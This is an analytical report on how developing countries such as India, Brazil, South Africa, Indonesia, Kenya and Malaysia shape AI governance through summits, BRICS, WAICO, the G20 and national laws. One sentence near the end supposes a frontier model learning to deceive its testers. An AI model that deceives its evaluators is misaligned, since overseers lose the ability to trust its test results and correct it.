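Some larger developing countries have found ways to take part in AI rule-making without waiting for a global fund. India hosted a summit, Brazil steered a joint statement by the BRICS countries, and South Africa chaired the G20. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has since expanded to include Indonesia and others. These governments have had more success in widening participation and setting agendas than in changing what AI developers must do.

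Their memberships overlap in different ways:

| Country | Paris statement | BRICS | WAICO founding member | Network of AI testing institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes, as co-chair | Member | No | No |
| Brazil | Yes | Member | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Yes | Member | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Member | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | Partner | Yes | No |

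### India as host

India wanted developing countries to have more say over AI, and it wanted to keep working relations with both Washington and Beijing. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with Emmanuel Macron, and India became the host of the next one. The Paris statement listed wider access to AI first among its priorities, which suited India, though it is unclear which government proposed that order.

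At the New Delhi summit, India chose the seven themes and obtained American, British and Chinese endorsements for a text that imposes no duties. It also used the event to attract business. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a commentary that welcomed the summit's turn away from "science-fiction worries", lists investment pledges of $15 billion from Google, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $35 billion from Amazon. The three companies had announced these pledges before the summit, so they were not a result of India's hosting.

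Hosting the summit also gave India a link to the UN process, as the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue held a consultation on its sidelines (IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026)). When the Dialogue met in July, India's minister called it "not merely a forum but a deciding forum" and said that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can participate meaningfully (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). However, the Dialogue has no power to make decisions, and India had been content with a voluntary text at its own summit five months earlier.

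India has since offered itself as a model for other developing countries. It is one of ten pilot countries in the AI for Good Lab, the ITU's project to expand the use of responsible AI. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) describes India's contribution as shared computing, open datasets and public digital infrastructure. At a workshop in October, participants discussed a "sandbox" in which developers could check a system's fairness, robustness and safety before it is widely used. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN has also hosted a briefing on the planned UN-supported network for capacity building.

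### India's rules at home

The Indian government published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They recommend relying on existing laws for now and do not propose a general AI law. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee, now sits on the UN Scientific Panel, which assesses the global evidence on AI.

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and organised it as a hub that shares work among universities and other partners. The institute has not joined the international testing network, although the network's largest exercise tested agents in Hindi and Telugu, two of India's most widely spoken languages. India would probably gain more influence over test methods by joining the network than by writing another declaration.

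India's government allocated ₹20 billion to AI for the financial year ending in March 2026 but spent only ₹3.79 billion, or 19%, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer that India's World prepared with AI assistance.

India's government has been more willing to use binding rules against visible harms. Amendments to its rules for online platforms took effect on 20 February 2026, during the summit. They require labels on realistic AI-generated content and removal of unlawful material within three hours of an official order, and they apply to foreign platforms too. The rules do not address biological weapons or loss of control, but they show that India can regulate when it chooses to.

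### Why India stayed out of WAICO

India sent a delegation to the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Its leader was a joint secretary, a fairly senior civil servant but not a minister. India did not sign the WAICO treaty. The government does not appear to have published its reasons, and most explanations come from commentators or unnamed officials.

The closest thing to an official account of India's position on China's new global AI organisation dates from 2025, before a regional summit in China. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body* reported that Indian officials thought India could endorse wording in favour of cooperation on AI without joining the organisation. One said the response would be "calibrated", and another said India could press for international norms from outside. Commentators also cite distrust of Chinese influence in critical technologies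 and poor relations between the two countries. Both explanations are plausible, particularly since India had joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance during its own summit, as Digital India's *India Joins Pax Silica at India AI Impact Summit 2026* records.

India chaired BRICS in 2026 and did much as the officials had described. BRICS ministers congratulated India on its summit and acknowledged the Shanghai conference, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. Zhang (2026) reports in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* that leaders met there in September and recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development.

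Seven BRICS members are among WAICO's 37 named members, which leaves India, the BRICS chair, in the minority that stayed out. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warned that staying out risked isolating India, but a country that chairs BRICS, belongs to Pax Silica and works with the ITU is hardly isolated. The more likely drawback is that India will have no vote if WAICO's Council starts to adopt technical standards. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* similarly argues that India gave up a seat in discussions with other developing countries to avoid the strategic risks of a Chinese-led body.

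India has stayed out of WAICO, but Indian start-ups still use Chinese technology. India's World reports that they often begin work on leading American models and later switch to cheaper Chinese open-weight ones. They therefore depend on both countries, regardless of which agreements India's government signs.

### Brazil and the BRICS statement

Brazil wanted the UN to lead on AI and wanted technology to be shared more widely. It chaired BRICS in 2025, and on 6 July, in Rio de Janeiro, the group's leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They agreed that governance should limit AI's dangers and serve every country, particularly those in the Global South. It should also respect sovereignty and operate under national rules and the UN Charter. The leaders also supported open-source AI and a leading role for the UN, according to Cardoso (2025) in *BRICS calls for open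 source for technology in a statement on AI*.

D'Auria, writing for Brazil's BRICS presidency, says the statement treats access to AI as a right of every country, whatever its stage of development. The statement creates no institution and places no duty on developers. It has lasted better than many declarations, since BRICS ministers under India's chairmanship reaffirmed their support for implementing it.

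Less than three weeks after the Rio meeting, Premier Li Qiang of China proposed WAICO, which is separate from the UN. Brazil became a founding signatory, although it says UN bodies should lead. It can defend this as consistent because one of WAICO's three priorities is to support the UN's work, but a second organisation could also draw time and money away from those UN bodies. Brazil still has to ratify the treaty, and its constitution requires Congress to approve it first.

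WAICO and BRICS already overlap a good deal. The main Rio declaration (BRICS, 2025) lists ten partner countries, which are more loosely tied to the group, such as Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Nigeria. Six of the ten have signed the WAICO treaty. India's World reports that China plans to expand WAICO through BRICS, so Brazil and India may find it hard to keep the two separate.

### Brazil's unfinished AI law

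Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's most important attempt to regulate AI, sorts AI systems by risk. The Senate's version would allow fines of up to R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's frontier AI law.

A committee of Brazil's Senate approved the AI bill on 5 December 2024, when Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, gave it a strong chance of passing. The full Senate passed it five days later, and it has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since then. The Chamber's president agreed to hold a vote on 27 May 2026, but political deadlock and the October elections delayed it, according to *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian law firm TozziniFreire. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal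 e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported in July that the vote would take place after the elections. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, together with 37 related proposals (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

Copyright is the most disputed part of the bill, which would make companies pay rights holders when they use protected works to train commercial AI systems. The Rio Times calls this requirement stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States. Technology companies warn that developers would train their models abroad instead, undermining R$23 billion in government AI investment. Artists and cultural organisations say that unless payment is enforceable, AI companies will profit from their work and give nothing back. The companies' warning has some merit because a developer can move training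 to another country much more easily than it can give up its Brazilian customers. For the same reason, a rule that applied to every model sold in Brazil would be harder to avoid than one that applied only to training there.

Brazilian regulators have meanwhile issued their own rules. Since 26 August 2026, a medical council resolution has barred AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. The telecommunications regulator requires operators to follow eight principles when they use AI, and the data protection authority, ANPD, is supervising three companies in a sandbox. Startupi also reports strict rules from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign.

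Brazil used its general data protection law to change a foreign company's conduct while its dedicated AI bill was still in the Senate. In July 2024 the data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data and threatened a daily fine. Meta suspended some of its generative AI tools in Brazil. The ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object.

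### South Africa's year in charge of the G20

South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025. It was the first African country to do so and the fourth developing country in a row, after Indonesia, India and Brazil. It wanted AI to serve African development, and one of its three task forces covered AI, data governance and innovation.

At their November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, G20 leaders issued a declaration supporting an AI for Africa initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation on computing power, skills and data. The United Arab Emirates separately promised $1 billion at the summit for AI projects in Africa. UNESCO and South Africa set up a facility to help governments write technology policies. These measures are useful for countries with small ministries, but the G20 set no rules for frontier AI.

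The United States boycotted the G20 summit and objected to any leaders' declaration in its absence. South Africa went ahead, and the other leaders adopted the text on the first day, though Argentina did not endorse it. Within weeks, the United States had taken over the presidency and refused to invite South Africa, the initiative's main sponsor, to the G20's 2026 meetings.

As host, India left out what the American government disliked and got its endorsement, while South Africa kept its own priorities and lost American participation. South Africa's text therefore has more on African needs but lacks the support of the country with most of the leading developers. American absence matters less for a programme on African skills, because others can pay for it, but it would make an agreement on testing frontier models unworkable.

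South Africa signed the WAICO treaty in July 2026, while it was excluded from the G20. The exclusion may have made WAICO more attractive, but South Africa's ties with China are much older than the dispute. South Africa has no AI statute, and its government's 2024 policy framework is advisory. Britain takes over the G20 in 2027, which gives South Africa a chance to return in time for the talks on the planned Manchester Compact.

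### Indonesia, Kenya and Malaysia in several camps

Indonesia joined BRICS in January 2025 and WAICO in July 2026. It is also a candidate for OECD membership, and OECD members would expect it to bring its laws closer to theirs. These ties give Indonesia access to Chinese training and give Western governments a reason to keep courting it. Indonesia's government also endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm when it joined the Bletchley Declaration.

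In January 2026, Indonesia blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's American company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia restored access about three weeks later, after the social network X promised in writing to prevent such misuse. Malaysia also temporarily blocked Grok.

xAI tightened Grok's image controls during those weeks. Britain, the EU and California were all putting pressure on the company too, so Indonesia cannot take sole credit. But the Indonesian government needed no AI developer of its own, no treaty and no access to the model before release. It needed evidence of harm, which was all over the internet, and a legal power to cut off the service.

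Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025. It belongs to the testing network and has signed the WAICO treaty. The network tested AI agents in nine languages, including Kiswahili. Kenya's membership probably helped get Kiswahili included, though the test also covered Hindi, Telugu and Farsi, which are spoken mainly in countries that are not members.

Kenyan courts have given the country some influence over foreign technology companies. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, to delete biometric data it had collected by scanning Kenyans' eyes. Kenyan workers have also labelled training data for foreign AI companies, but this gives Kenya less leverage than its data law does, because a company can move labelling work to another low-wage country.

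Malaysia has dealt more practically with both the United States and China. It has attracted many data centres that run on American chips. In July 2025 it protected its supply by requiring permits to export or transship powerful American AI chips, a response to American worries that they were reaching China. A year later it accepted cooperation from China and helped to found WAICO.

Malaysia also used its year as chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to promote a regional AI safety network, which ASEAN leaders backed in October 2025. The network would suit smaller countries that can't each pay for a testing institute, but it will need staff and access to models before it can test anything.

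### The African Union as a bloc

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, and the 54 that belong to the UN have 28% of the votes in the General Assembly. The AU's ministers endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024, which encourages each country to write its own policy, develop skills and data, and manage risks. The AU also wants African countries to take more consistent positions abroad.

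The African Union (AU) became better placed to pursue influence in 2023, when the G20, chaired by India, admitted it as a permanent member. The AU Commission later endorsed the Paris statement, which gave all AU members at least indirect representation, though only seven African countries endorsed the text themselves.

The continental strategy is not binding. African governments can also make treaties through the AU, but the process is slow. They adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, and it took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. An African AI treaty that took as long would do little about current risks.

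Money is another weakness. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African leaders backed a plan for a $60 billion AI fund, which depends on contributions from governments, companies and donors. India's World reports that China has announced a cooperation centre with the AU and 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If China divided each year's 1,000 places equally among the other 37 founding members of WAICO, each country would get about 27 a year. That could be enough to help a small ministry in Lesotho, but it is too few to affect Ethiopia's labour market.

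African leaders share several complaints. At the Security Council in September 2025, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", Algeria pointed to low internet coverage, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled earlier technologies that had harmed the continent, according to CADE. African leaders can agree on these complaints more easily than on a remedy. Thirteen African countries have signed the WAICO treaty and one belongs to the testing network, so the AU could not easily choose between the two.

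### When each method works

These countries have used five main methods, and each depends on different conditions.

| Method | What it can change | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Themes, outline and guest list | The host can pay, and the powerful states are willing to come |
| Voting as a bloc | UN mandates, budgets and appointments | A majority can decide, and the bloc holds together |
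| Joining rival organisations | Access to training, chips and models | Each side wants the country, and neither demands loyalty |
| Supplying co-chairs and experts | The wording of summaries and assessments | They hold the pen, and have staff to help them |
| National law | What companies do in that country | The market is worth keeping, and a regulator can find and punish breaches |

Hosting an AI summit gives a country influence for about a year. India made access and development the core of its summit, but the Swiss government has already chosen a different motto for 2027. A host that wants its work to last has to hand it to an institution with a budget and permanent staff, which India did not do with the seven projects in its declaration.

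Developing countries could have a lot of power at the UN by voting as a bloc. Their negotiating group has 134 members, enough for a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly if they all vote the same way. They could use those votes to renew the Global Dialogue or change its mandate, but not to force an American laboratory to give outsiders access.

Countries are under more pressure not to join rival bodies than they were when Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The US State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of its statement on AI opportunity against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The letter did not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it as of mid-August 2026, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). If Washington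 did force countries to choose between rival bodies, those that rely on American chips would have the most to lose, while those with several suppliers could resist for longer.

Developing countries have supplied many of the diplomats who run UN negotiations on AI. Zambia and Sweden co-led the talks on the Global Digital Compact, and Costa Rica and Spain co-led those on the resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. The job suits small states because it requires a few able diplomats rather than a large economy. But co-chairs lose their authority if they favour their own country, so co-chairing is better for getting a neglected subject into the text than for winning a dispute. Scientists on expert panels are similarly limited because they serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries.

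National law is the only one of the five methods that can directly oblige a company to act, and it works best on visible harms. Indonesian officials could look at the images Grok had produced, but they would not have been able to see a model in a Californian laboratory learning to deceive its testers.

### Does the Global South have a common position?

Sceptics doubt that "the Global South" is a useful category in AI politics, and the November 2026 vote on Russia's draft resolution is good evidence for their view. Mexico voted for it, Zambia abstained and Paraguay voted against. The draft received 79 votes in favour, so even if all of them came from the developing countries' group, at least 55 of its 134 members did not vote for it.

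Their interests differ too. India wants to build its own models and is wary of China, while Brazil wants protection for its artists and Malaysia wants data centres. Governments that mainly import AI may favour strict duties on suppliers, while those hoping for a domestic AI industry may resist them. CADE reports that at the Security Council in 2025, Panama asked for a global framework on transparency and accountability. Two months earlier, the BRICS leaders had put more weight on sovereignty and national rules.

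Defenders of joint action can reply that a coalition does not need to agree on everything. Developing countries widely agree that they need computing power, skills, data in their own languages and more say in decisions. Rich countries are no more united, since the American government attacks the duties that the EU enforces on frontier models, but few would say this prevents the G7 from cooperating on child safety.

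The November vote is also an imperfect test, because Mexico and Zambia did not disagree about whether poor countries should have more influence. Mexico's reservation was about mandates and Zambia's was about money. A text with funding and a less divisive sponsor than Russia might have united them. The sceptics are right that there is no shared view on who should lead the UN's work or how far to trust China or the United States. There is not yet a "Global South position" on frontier safety, and anyone who claims to speak for it deserves some suspicion.

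### Can countries without leading AI companies affect safety rules?

The other objection is that developing countries have less power over frontier developers than the developers' home governments do. Most of these developers are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments can inspect their laboratories, control exports and hold executives to account. If Brazil or Kenya passed a law, a developer could ignore it, withdraw its product or wait for the US government to threaten retaliation.

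The EU has only one developer of note, Mistral AI, but it has influence because companies follow its rules in order to sell there. India's market is also attractive. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, and the company had offered Indians a free year of a cheaper subscription to attract more. But many of those users pay little or nothing. A company would lose less revenue by leaving India than by leaving the EU, so India has less bargaining power than one would expect from its population. That power will grow if incomes and paid use rise.

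Brazil successfully used its control over residents' personal data against Meta. Such control is less effective for text and images that developers have already copied from the open web, because a regulator can't easily make a company remove them from a trained model.

Energy and land give governments something to trade with companies that need data centres. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion plan for a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. A government could in theory ask for safety reports in return for a permit. Before construction, though, the company can choose another country, and the government usually wants the investment badly. The government has a stronger position once the data centre is built and equipped, because moving would be expensive.

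The few countries that dominate the supply of a mineral have more leverage. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, and its 2020 ban on exporting raw ore pushed foreign companies to build smelters there. But nickel is used mostly in steel and batteries, so a similar ban would hurt carmakers more than AI developers. Chile and Argentina, which have large reserves of copper or lithium, joined Pax Silica in 2026. They may get investment or access to technology in exchange for their minerals, but neither has publicly asked for safer models.

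Governments have so far used these assets mainly to obtain money, factories and protection from visible abuses. They could also use them for frontier safety without building a large testing institute. Companies that sell the most powerful models in the EU already have to evaluate them and document the results. India, Brazil and Indonesia together have about 1.9 billion people, more than four times the EU's population. If the three countries required a copy of the EU evaluation results before a ministry could buy a model, developers could comply at little extra cost, and any that refused would lose public contracts in three large markets. The three governments would still need specialists who could understand the documents, and Brazil's legislature would have to agree on the rule.
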